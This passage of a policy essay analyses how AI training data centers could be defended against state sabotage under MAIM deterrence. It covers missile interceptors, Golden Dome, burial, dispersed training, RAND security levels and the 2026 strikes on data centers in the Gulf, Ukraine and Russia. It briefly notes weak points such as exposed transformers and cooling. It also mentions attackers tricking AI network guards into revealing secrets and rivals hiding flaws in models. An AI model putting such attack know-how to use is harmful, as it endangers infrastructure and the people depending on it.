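At 2.5 interceptors per missile, the entire stock is enough to engage roughly 500 ballistic missiles, and it has to cover every American base, city and ally. Defending one campus against 52 missiles would take 130 interceptors, and defending ten campuses on that scale would take more than the entire stock. In a war, generals would surely send the interceptors elsewhere first.

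However, few of these weapons threaten a data center in Texas. Shaheds lack the range to reach it from China, and a salvo of intercontinental missiles would look like the start of a nuclear war even if the warheads were conventional. Cruise missiles from submarines are more plausible, as are small drones launched by agents nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 such drones in trucks and used them to strike bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Patriots would be little use against a drone attack like this, but guns, jammers and nets might stop much of it, and any large developer could afford them.

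### Golden Dome

The United States is also building a national missile defense that would cover data centers. President Donald Trump ordered the program, now named Golden Dome, in January 2025 and asked for protection against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". That describes a thick defense, meant to stop a major power's full attack, but the program's current plans are closer to a thin one, which can stop a small or crude attack. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that it gives priority to attacks by rogue states and to surprise attacks on the country's leaders, neither of which describes a Chinese strike on a training campus.

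Guetlein described a first stage, due in 2028, that mostly connects existing systems, and a second, due in 2035, that relies on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* quotes him as saying that one site is working, that construction has begun at others, and that two tests of the command system succeeded. In November his deputy said that the program had committed all its 2026 money to contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Money for 2027 was less certain. The Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion through a one-time budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget, an approach that Senate appropriators said threatened the program. They proposed adding $9.4 billion and demanded an independent cost estimate.

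Guetlein prices the system at $185 billion. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimated in May that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures describe different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. Most of the gap comes from interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch. Because satellites circle the Earth, nearly all of them are too far from any given launch to reach the missile in time. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the 7,800 interceptors in the estimate could engage only ten targets at once and account for more than 60 percent of the total. That is roughly $70 billion for each missile the layer can engage at once, and an enemy could defeat it by launching more than ten missiles together.

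Defense One (2026) reports that the estimate falls to $448 billion without the orbital interceptors. Guetlein told Congress that he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Twelve companies are building prototypes, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flight tests are planned from 2027, with a final test in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030. If intelligence recursion arrives before then, the most ambitious part of Golden Dome will come too late to affect it.

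Russia and China object to the system anyway. They said in a joint statement in May 2026 that the project "poses an obvious threat to strategic stability" and ignores the connection between offensive and defensive weapons (Reuters, *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*). They described it as an unlimited global system that would destroy peer adversaries' missiles before launch and at every stage of flight. Russia raised the project again in October, in a joint statement with Belarus at the United Nations (Vesti.ru, *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*).

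The joint statement from Moscow and Beijing makes the old ABM argument about nuclear retaliation. That argument doesn't concern AI, so it is poor evidence of how the two governments would respond to a few guns and interceptors at a data center. Guetlein described his narrower goals four months after the statement, but they may not reassure Moscow or Beijing much, because he could face pressure to expand the system, as McNamara expected with his own "thin" system.

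### Why a campus is easier to disable than to destroy

A training campus may hold hundreds of thousands of chips in several large halls, so destroying most of them would take many accurate hits. But the chips need constant electricity and cooling, and both depend on equipment that usually stands in the open. High-voltage lines enter through a small number of substations, where transformers reduce the voltage. Pumps move heat from the halls to chillers or cooling towers. If either system fails, operators have to shut down the chips within minutes, even if the chips themselves are undamaged.

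Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants among the targets for both physical strikes and cyberattacks. Electrical equipment is also easy to damage. A drone warhead that would damage only one corner of a computer hall can wreck a transformer, and so can a rifle. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. A campus that draws a gigawatt through one or two substations is much less able to reroute power.

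Repairs could also take longer than 27 days. Large transformers are mostly built to order, and American buyers in 2025 commonly waited two years or more for one. An owner with no spares might have tens of billions of dollars' worth of undamaged chips and no way to run them. The owner could buy spare transformers, pumps and chillers for a tiny fraction of that sum and store them off-site. On-site gas turbines also help, although they can be attacked too.

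The Gulf offers the only recent evidence of how long a data center takes to recover from an attack. A handful of Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in March 2026, and about six months later the company still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Some of that delay may be due to the danger of further attacks rather than the time needed for repairs.

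### What burial costs and protects

Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a large data center takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They expect a whole project to cost several hundred billion dollars, and say that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small one. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be nearly impossible. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the project during the years of construction.

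*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports lower figures from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. He says an underground, nuclear-hardened data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. It takes over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an above-ground one. A shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

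According to Hall's numbers, building underground takes between the same time and a little over twice as long as building on the surface, far less than the three to five times estimated by Hendrycks and colleagues. The estimates are for different projects, since most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block, while Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the largest computers in the world. Hall also sells bunkers, so he has a reason to make them sound practical.

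Even so, at his price the concrete may not be the main expense. The developer Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, covers about 4 million square feet for 1.2 gigawatts. At an extra $1,000 per square foot, burying a site that size would add about $4 billion. If the site cost as much as the $30 billion Abu Dhabi cluster, burial would raise the total by about an eighth. The real figure could be several times higher, because nobody has built underground at that scale. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers could probably still afford it.

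Removing heat is a bigger obstacle to burying a data center than cost. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and rock carries heat away too slowly to help. Removing a gigawatt by evaporation takes about 400 kilograms of water every second, and the cooling towers have to stand in the open air. The power lines also have to come in from the surface. A bunker therefore protects the chips, but an attacker can still shut down the site almost as easily as before by hitting the cooling towers or power lines.

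This still helps the owner, because cooling towers are quicker to replace than chips. Most plausible attackers also lack weapons that can reach even a shallow bunker. The American bombs that hit Fordow had to come from a large bomber directly overhead. China has no realistic way to fly one over Texas, so a few meters of soil and reinforced concrete might be enough there.

The United Arab Emirates appears to be combining dispersal, burial and interceptors. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September 2026 that officials were revising their five-gigawatt AI campus. It will probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Officials are considering putting some of the data centers underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Three of the sources said the new design includes interceptors and jammers,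 and another mentioned blast-resistant concrete with backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt will go ahead mostly as planned. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was on schedule and that it reviews the details continuously. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

### Splitting the training across sites

Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more places. Copies of a finished model that answer questions or write software are simple to disperse because each copy works alone. Much of an intelligence recursion would also be simple to disperse, since thousands of AIs would run their own experiments. Training one large model is harder to split across sites.

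Training is usually divided by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of data to process. After each step, the groups combine their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 16 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter. Sending a full set of adjustments over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. If the step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Distance matters much less than the link's capacity, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five thousandths of a second.

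An owner can lay more fiber between the sites, compress the adjustments, or exchange them less often. If the sites in the example combine their work only once every 100 steps, they wait 16 seconds in every 1,000. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of machines worked separately for about 500 steps at a time. The method matched ordinary training in tests, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

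The largest open demonstrations remain far from the frontier. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. In March 2026 the Templar project reported Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, that run took

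6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, put xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more.

Large companies have much better connections than volunteers. Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to let sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same training job. Companies rarely publish how far apart their sites are or how much efficiency they lose, so the largest long-distance run may well be unknown to outsiders. Google and Microsoft have described training across a few big campuses. An attacker would have to hit two to five places, not hundreds, and could also target the fiber between them.

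### Copies and spare chips

Copying the model is by far the cheapest protection. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist whom Jones interviewed, recommends keeping data in more than one region as the least expensive way to protect it. The trillion-parameter model in the example takes up 2 terabytes. A full snapshot, which includes the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up perhaps 14 terabytes, and a link between sites could send it in about two minutes. An owner who sends a snapshot every hour would lose at most about an hour of training in an attack. However, each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model, and a copy is useless without chips to run it on.

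Spare chips are expensive to keep. Setting aside a fifth of a $30 billion cluster would leave $6 billion of equipment idle while newer chips made it obsolete, and the spares would need their own building, power and cooling to be usable after an attack. Large developers would do better to reassign chips from the campuses that serve their customers, though this would slow or reduce those services. A company with one large campus and few customers would have few other chips to reassign.

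### Comparing the measures by months of delay

Interceptors prevent hits, bunkers limit the damage from them, and dispersal and copies let the work continue elsewhere. These defenses can be compared by how much delay an attack would still cause. The next table does this for a project with a year of work left. It assumes that three hits wreck the power and cooling equipment and that replacing it takes six months, about as long as Amazon's disruption had lasted. It also assumes that eight hits destroy the halls and that rebuilding them takes 24 months, which is within Hall's range for above-ground construction. The interceptors again stop nine missiles in ten, and all the sites keep copies of the model elsewhere.

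| Protection | Delay if the attacker aims at power and cooling | Delay if the attacker aims at the halls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 24 months |
| Interceptors against 20 missiles | 1.9 months on average | Almost none |
| Interceptors against 40 missiles | 4.7 months on average | 1 month on average |
| Spare power and cooling equipment | 1 month | 24 months |
| Burial | 6 months | None |
| Burial and spare equipment | 1 month | None |
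| Five equal sites, one disabled | 1.2 months | 3 months |

If a project is spread across five sites, losing one slows the work. If that site is out of action for six months, the project does 4.8 months' work in that time and finishes 1.2 months late. If the site never comes back, a year of work takes 15 months. An attacker who can disable all five sites causes the same delay as one who disables a single undefended campus.

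Delaney counted an attack as effective if it caused a delay of at least six months. By that standard, a stock of spare transformers and chillers defeats an attack on the power supply more reliably than a battery of interceptors, and costs much less. The interceptor figures are averages of two very different outcomes, no delay and a long one. Interceptors protect the halls better than the power supply, because landing the eight hits needed against the halls is much harder than landing the three needed against the power supply. A bunker alone hardly changes the rival's best attack, which is to aim at the surface equipment.

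These comparisons support the third premise of the case against defending data centers, that defenses make a maiming attack less likely to succeed, but mainly for cheap measures that hardly anyone would call fortification. They give mixed support to the fourth premise, that the rival cannot cheaply offset the defenses. An attacker can cheaply overwhelm interceptors with more drones if it can get them close enough. Spares force it to attack repeatedly, and the owner will expect every attack after the first. Dispersal forces it to find and hit several sites at nearly the same time, and an attack that large is hard to keep limited.

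### What a rival can still see

A data center is just as visible with interceptors as without them. Analysts can still count its halls, cooling units and power lines in satellite images, which can also show the launchers. The rival has reason to worry about the owner's intentions, but it knows where the project is and roughly how large it could be.

Burying a data center prevents a rival from seeing from above how many halls are finished or when the equipment is installed. The rival can still detect the scale of the site, because a gigawatt of heat has to be released somewhere and cables have to run into the site.

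Dispersal could hide much more. Twenty sites of 50 megawatts each look like ordinary cloud data centers, and most sites of that kind serve ordinary customers. A rival would have to work out which sites belonged to the project, and might attack hospitals' and banks' computers by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to tell dangerous projects from consumer services so that sabotage can spare the consumer services. Spreading a project out to survive missiles makes this harder, even if the owner doesn't mean to conceal anything. The rival would then depend more on spies and hackers to find the project, and concrete and interceptors would not keep them out.

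## Cyber defense and the loss of limited ways to attack

MAIM relies more on spies and hackers than on missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes on data centers "likely unnecessary" and want states to develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that missiles aren't needed. Training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so a developer may blame bad luck for a poor result that sabotage caused, and a government that doesn't notice an attack won't retaliate. If rivals would mostly attack this way, strong computer security at an AI company may weaken MAIM more than missile defenses would.

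### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* argues that better security could make the rivalry more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state-backed project to be much harder to penetrate than today's companies. It could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance would make covert sabotage harder. A rival that still wanted to stop the project would have only missiles left. In their example, a government wrongly believes that its opponent is training its most advanced AI yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building to uphold deterrence, at the risk of nuclear war.

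Even imperfect defenses could destabilize deterrence. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this may happen if only some rivals lose their cyber options, or if cyberattacks still work but do too little damage. They also note that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed very damaging attacks in wartime. This partly undercuts their argument, because if cyberattacks can do little damage to a serious AI project today, rivals lose little when better security blocks them.

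The argument also assumes that a rival will turn to harsher methods once the milder ones fail, when it might give up instead. Suppose the rival first tries a cyberattack, which has almost no downside for it and a 0.6 chance of disabling the project. If that fails, it can fire missiles, with a 0.9 chance of success. Stopping the project is worth 10 to the rival, as in the earlier model, so it fires the missiles if its loss from launching them, K, is below 9. Now suppose the owner improves its security so that a cyberattack has only a 0.1 chance of success. If K is 7, the chance of a missile attack rises from 40 to 90 percent. If K is 10, the rival gives up after the cyberattack fails, so the project's chance of surviving rises from 40 to 90 percent.

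An owner who knew that K was 7 would stay out of the race either way, because the two kinds of attack together would stop the project more than nine times in ten. But an owner might misjudge K. Hardly anyone doubts that China would hack an American laboratory, but many people doubt that it would bomb one, so an owner with secure computers is more likely to risk entering the race.

One reason to think K is high, according to Delaney, is that governments already hack each other routinely, whereas a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would break sharply with current norms. But he also thinks most governments would take large risks to preserve their sovereignty.

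Both outcomes have historical precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. According to the New York Times reporter David Sanger, one American motive was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Sabotage substituted for a strike, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect, although Israel did bomb Iran 15 years later. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar worm against North Korea's nuclear program and failed because the country had thoroughly isolated its key computers. The United States did not bomb North Korea, which had tested nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul.

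The United States and China resemble North Korea in this respect, because attacking either could lead to nuclear war. Two cases aren't enough to be sure, but they suggest that very secure AI projects would more often end deterrence by sabotage than provoke missile strikes.

### How secure a laboratory should be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and people on both sides of this dispute now use them. Weights are a model's parameters, and whoever steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods of stealing weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough against amateurs and level 3 as enough against crime syndicates or disloyal insiders. Level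 5 is for a developer that a government has made a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines this highest level cautiously, as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber forces.

Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want security level 5, because without it rivals could see into each other's projects and interfere with them by cyberattack, which would make missile strikes less likely. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* instead proposes a national effort to reach that level.

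Both sides want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, releasing its weights publicly could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them, because nobody can take back a public release. They recommend enough security to stop well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who would leak a model for ideological reasons. This is close to level 3, since RAND's third class of attackers includes terrorists and disgruntled employees.

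They think trying to keep out a superpower would be a mistake. Doing so could take years of extreme effort, and companies would have to move their staff to an isolated site. They add that at most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and excluding them would send that talent abroad. They also warn that these measures would increase the risk of escalation under MAIM.

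This compromise depends on a wide gap between what terrorists can do and what governments can do. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Security that stops a criminal gang this year may fail against the same gang with a better model next year, and a developer that strengthens its defenses to keep up will also shut out more governments. Barnett and Scher say deterrence by sabotage requires security that stops non-state thieves but not states, and that may soon be impossible to achieve.

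Waiting to see whether that happens is risky, because the first version of the SL5 standard concentrates on measures that developers have to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. However, this also gives a rival years of warning, and losing access slowly should provoke it less than losing access suddenly.

### Stopping thieves without stopping saboteurs

The policy conflict would mostly disappear if a developer could keep its model from being stolen while leaving the project open to sabotage. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping data secret) from integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). RAND considered only the theft or copying of weights and set aside integrity and availability, so a laboratory could in principle reach RAND's level 5 and still be easy to shut down.

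Some measures do stop thieves more than saboteurs. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, copying the model out takes 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an incoming harmful command of a few kilobytes. An attack that cuts a data center's power or cooling doesn't give the attacker a copy of the model, so a developer could guard its weights closely but protect the electrical equipment only to ordinary industrial standards.

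Tampering with a model is harder to separate from theft. An attacker with a stolen password, a bribed employee or a compromised supplier can often use the same access to copy files or alter them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a level 5 design that protects both the secrecy and the integrity of trained models. It divides the system into isolated parts, uses one-way data links, and restricts outside connections and software changes. The design is for running finished models and would suit training less well, because researchers change the software all the time. Training may therefore stay open to tampering for longer.

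Even if defenses could block spying and theft without making sabotage harder, MAIM would still have two problems. First, a rival that could cut the power but not read the developer's files would be able to stop the project without knowing when to do it. Second, a rival that could no longer steal models would have more to gain from sabotage. Delaney notes that if China could steal American models until late in the race, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no reason to attack.

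### Whether delay is enough

MIRI objects that sabotage only delays a project, because developers can restart from an earlier copy. This objection applies even if the project is poorly defended. Attacks that destroy hardware have limits too. By MIRI's estimate, Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar weapon against AI chips would have to work on different equipment run by different companies, and operators could switch off the power before the weapon spread.

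A cluster that permanently lost 11 percent of its chips would need about 13.5 months to do a year's work. An attack would have to destroy a third of the chips to delay that work by six months, the shortest delay Delaney counts as effective. Stuxnet's 11 percent isn't an upper limit, though, because a power or cooling failure stops every chip at once. A campaign could also continue for years, although Barnett and Scher wonder whether saboteurs would run out of methods as their targets fixed one weakness after another.

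Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only that sabotage would create a stalemate that "postpones" superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a temporary halt could be worthwhile, particularly if a catastrophe seemed close, because it would leave more time for safety research. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both countries without stopping either, which is consistent with both this reply and the objection.

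Delay eases the fear of losing control of AI more than it eases the fear of domination. Suppose one country is 24 months from superintelligence and its rival is 30 months away. If each slows the other's work by a fifth, they need 30 and 37.5 months, and the lead grows from 6 months to 7.5. Both countries gain time for safety research, but the one behind has more reason to fear domination. The effect of cyber defenses depends on who has them. If the leader's security limits its own slowdown to a twentieth, its lead grows to about a year. If the laggard has the better security instead, the lead shrinks to less than two months.

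Sabotage can work without causing any delay. Delaney points out that China could hide flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model with military work. Protecting the model's integrity would defend against this, but the developer would also have to prove to American generals that nobody had altered it.

### Secrecy and mistaken attacks

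A rival also has to know what it is attacking. AI Frontiers argues that chips, computing power and data centers, which are the easiest things to count, are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Intelligence services could miss a breakthrough like this, or raise a false alarm when a country bought chips for an ordinary cloud service. They would also have to watch many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and a breakthrough could come faster than they could report it.

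The essay predicts that both countries will respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that makes their progress look slower. Spying would add to the tension, because someone who breaks in to check a rival's progress can also steal the work.

More secrecy can make mistaken attacks either more or less common. In the earlier timing model, with K at 4 and a 0.9 chance of success, attacking immediately was worthwhile if the rival was more than 44 percent sure that the project was dangerous. The next table gives the chance that the rival attacks a harmless project, depending on how suspicious it was at first and how often its spies are right.

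| Spies' reports | Initial suspicion 20% | Initial suspicion 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 8% | 5% |
| Right 60% of the time | 0% | 20% |
| No information | 0% | 50% |

A rival that starts out fairly trusting never attacks if its spies learn little, so it lets every dangerous project through. A rival that starts out alarmed attacks in the same situation, and it attacks harmless projects more often the less it knows. Secrecy also removes the alarmed rival's best reason to wait, the prospect of learning more later.

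If strong cybersecurity has left missiles as the rival's only way to attack and K is 7, the rival has to be 78 percent sure before it attacks, and vague reports can't make it that sure. Stronger secrecy therefore leads to mistaken attacks mainly when the rival is already frightened and thinks it can attack without disastrous consequences.

Complete secrecy probably can't be achieved. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that research ideas, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Even if the weights had Level 5 protection, a foreign government could still learn something from employees. But unless the two countries agreed to inspections, it would have to judge its rival's progress largely from rumors and satellite images.

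### Hackers and defenders in 2026

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. By mid-2026 there was more evidence. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos, was reportedly able to break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. According to CSIS, most assessments held that China already had similar models or would have them in a little under a year.

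Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do. For this reason, the leading American companies initially gave the models only to trusted users. But finding a flaw is quicker than repairing it on every machine that has it. CSIS thinks AI could come to favor defenders if they adopt it quickly, and warns of severe vulnerability until they do. The best defensive results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. AI also creates new weaknesses. Attackers can trick an AI that guards a network into revealing secrets, and some experts warn that more than 10 percent of AI coding work introduces new flaws.

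This evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage for now, but most of it concerns ordinary companies, utilities and government networks. A frontier AI developer can defend itself better than a water utility can, because it has the newest models before anyone else, enough chips to run thousands of copies, and engineers who can make repairs the same day. But its software changes constantly, and fixing code doesn't protect against an employee who takes a bribe. If the advantage moves to defenders, frontier developers will probably be among the first organizations to benefit, and MAIM depends on rivals being able to sabotage them.

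A government that expects to lose access to a rival's laboratories has a reason to get in while it can. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually go undiscovered for years, so a state could hide in a developer's systems now and decide later whether to do damage. If the developer found the intruder during a crisis, it would have trouble telling whether the rival had only been watching the project or was about to sabotage it.

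## Defending data centers on allied territory

The United States would defend a data center in Texas as part of its own territory. If American companies build one in the United Arab Emirates, a third government becomes involved, besides the United States and the attacker. The United States is the patron, which protects an ally, and the Emirates are the host, the ally where the data center is located. The attacker may be China, which has reason to fear an American superintelligence project, or Iran, which could attack the same building simply because it is at war with the United States and the building is close. The host has to defend itself against Iran whatever it thinks about superintelligence, and some of those defenses will also work against China.

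An American promise to defend the host lowers an attacker's chance of success, because it brings interceptors, radars and fighter aircraft. It also raises K, the cost of attacking in the earlier model, but only as far as the attacker believes the promise. Suppose a rival puts the cost of attacking a campus in Texas at 7. Attacking one in the Gulf costs it 1 for certain, in lost trade and goodwill, and another 6 if the United States treats the attack as one on itself. If the rival gives that a probability of p, then

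K = 1 + 6p.

When p is 0.5, K is 4, the value at which moderate defenses led to war. The war band disappears only if p is above about 0.83. With these numbers, partly defending a campus abroad is more dangerous than partly defending the same campus at home, because the rival is less sure of the consequences of an attack.

An American crew on the missile battery would probably make the United States more likely to respond to an attack. The American garrison in West Berlin could never have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and made it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. An Emirati crew could stop as many missiles with the same launchers, but attacking it would carry less risk of an American response.

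No published work appears to argue directly that defending data centers on allied soil would undermine MAIM. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* comes closest. It warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Others worry that the sites will have too little protection. Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025) reports the view of Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, that the Gulf sites would be within easy reach of Iranian drones and missiles. He wanted Congress to make the American companies building there pay $3 billion a year toward defending the sites. At about $4 million each, that would buy 750 Patriot interceptors a year, far more than the United States has been receiving.

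### The attacks of 2026

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres?* calls this the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, though Iran may not have been aiming at the site. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the attacks disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf for more than a day.

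AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are clusters of data centers, so that a service should keep running if one zone fails. After the March attack, it advised customers in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that the company is replacing equipment in the Emirates and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Spreading a service across a few neighboring zones protects it against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can hit more than one zone.

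RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it is highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) told state media that it attacked them to find out what role they played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. On April 2 it claimed new attacks on Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, which it called a response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)). The Oracle claim looks exaggerated. Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* mentions only slight damage to the front of a building that Oracle used, caused by debris from an intercepted drone.

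The day after that claim, an Iranian military spokesman published a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. He made the threat conditional on the United States bombing Iranian power and desalination plants. By November the condition was broader. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack data centers that American companies were building in the region if President Trump resumed the war. Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, interprets this as an attempt to make renewed fighting more damaging economically and politically. He also notes that Rezaei offered no evidence for the crisis he predicted.

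Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September. A drone hit a data center in a Kyiv business district and killed four people nearby, and the attacks cut off about 100,000 households from the internet (Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). On September 25 Russia damaged a site belonging to the telecom company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The Parkovyi data center closed for good on October 1, but its owner had moved customers' data to the European Union (UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations*). Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026) lists three more attacks in October, including a ballistic missile strike on October 19 that damaged Datagroup's data center beyond repair.

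Russia's defense ministry justified these attacks by claiming that Ukrainian forces used the sites for intelligence, communications and data storage (Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes* (2026)). Ukrainian officials denied that the sites were military targets and said that Russia wanted to disrupt ordinary life.

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud service. Ukrainian drones shut down a data center at Sasovo on October 8, damaged one in the Kaluga region on October 9 and hit another in Vladimir that weekend. Two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models were at Sasovo and the other was in Vladimir. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) cites a Russian newspaper's report that replacing the equipment could take up to six months.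 The owner of a small dating app told Reuters that he couldn't reach his backup because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

President Zelensky called the Kaluga attack "our tit-for-tat response", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the United States and China. But he expects them to set Russian AI back further, because the supercomputers ran on American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

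None of the three governments claimed to be stopping a dangerous AI project, and no account of the attacks suggests that they were. But the strikes on Yandex resembled a maiming attack in their effect. Someone who saw only the damage could have mistaken a reprisal for an attempt to keep Russia out of the AI race.

These attacks are poor evidence about whether a government would bomb a data center in peacetime, because all three attackers were already at war and had little more to lose by hitting another target. They do show that retaliation in kind may not deter further attacks. Russia destroyed the Datagroup site eight days after the weekend on which Ukraine hit Vladimir. The American military presence in the Gulf did not deter Iran either, and Iran attacked Gulf countries partly because American forces were there.

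### Sentinel and the size of an attack

The case for MAIM depends on a host's defenses stopping regional drones and missiles while leaving a major power's threat of sabotage credible. In 1967 McNamara claimed to have found such a balance. The limited missile defense he announced, which the Pentagon soon named Sentinel, was supposed to stop a Chinese attack without threatening the Soviet deterrent. It would have had several hundred interceptors and cost about $5 billion. China had tested a hydrogen bomb that June but had no missile that could reach the United States, and it would have only a few for years. The Soviet Union had enough missiles to overwhelm the system.

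McNamara also justified Sentinel as a way to show Asian countries that the United States meant to deter Chinese nuclear blackmail, and so give them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. A patron can offer a thin defense partly to make its promises to allies more convincing.

The Soviet Union responded mildly to Sentinel. In June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to keep funding the system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on missile defenses. Supporters of Sentinel said the vote had caused the offer, though the timing doesn't prove it. A Soviet planner who believed McNamara's account of the system's purpose would have been right for only eighteen months, until Nixon redirected it to protect missile silos from a Soviet attack.

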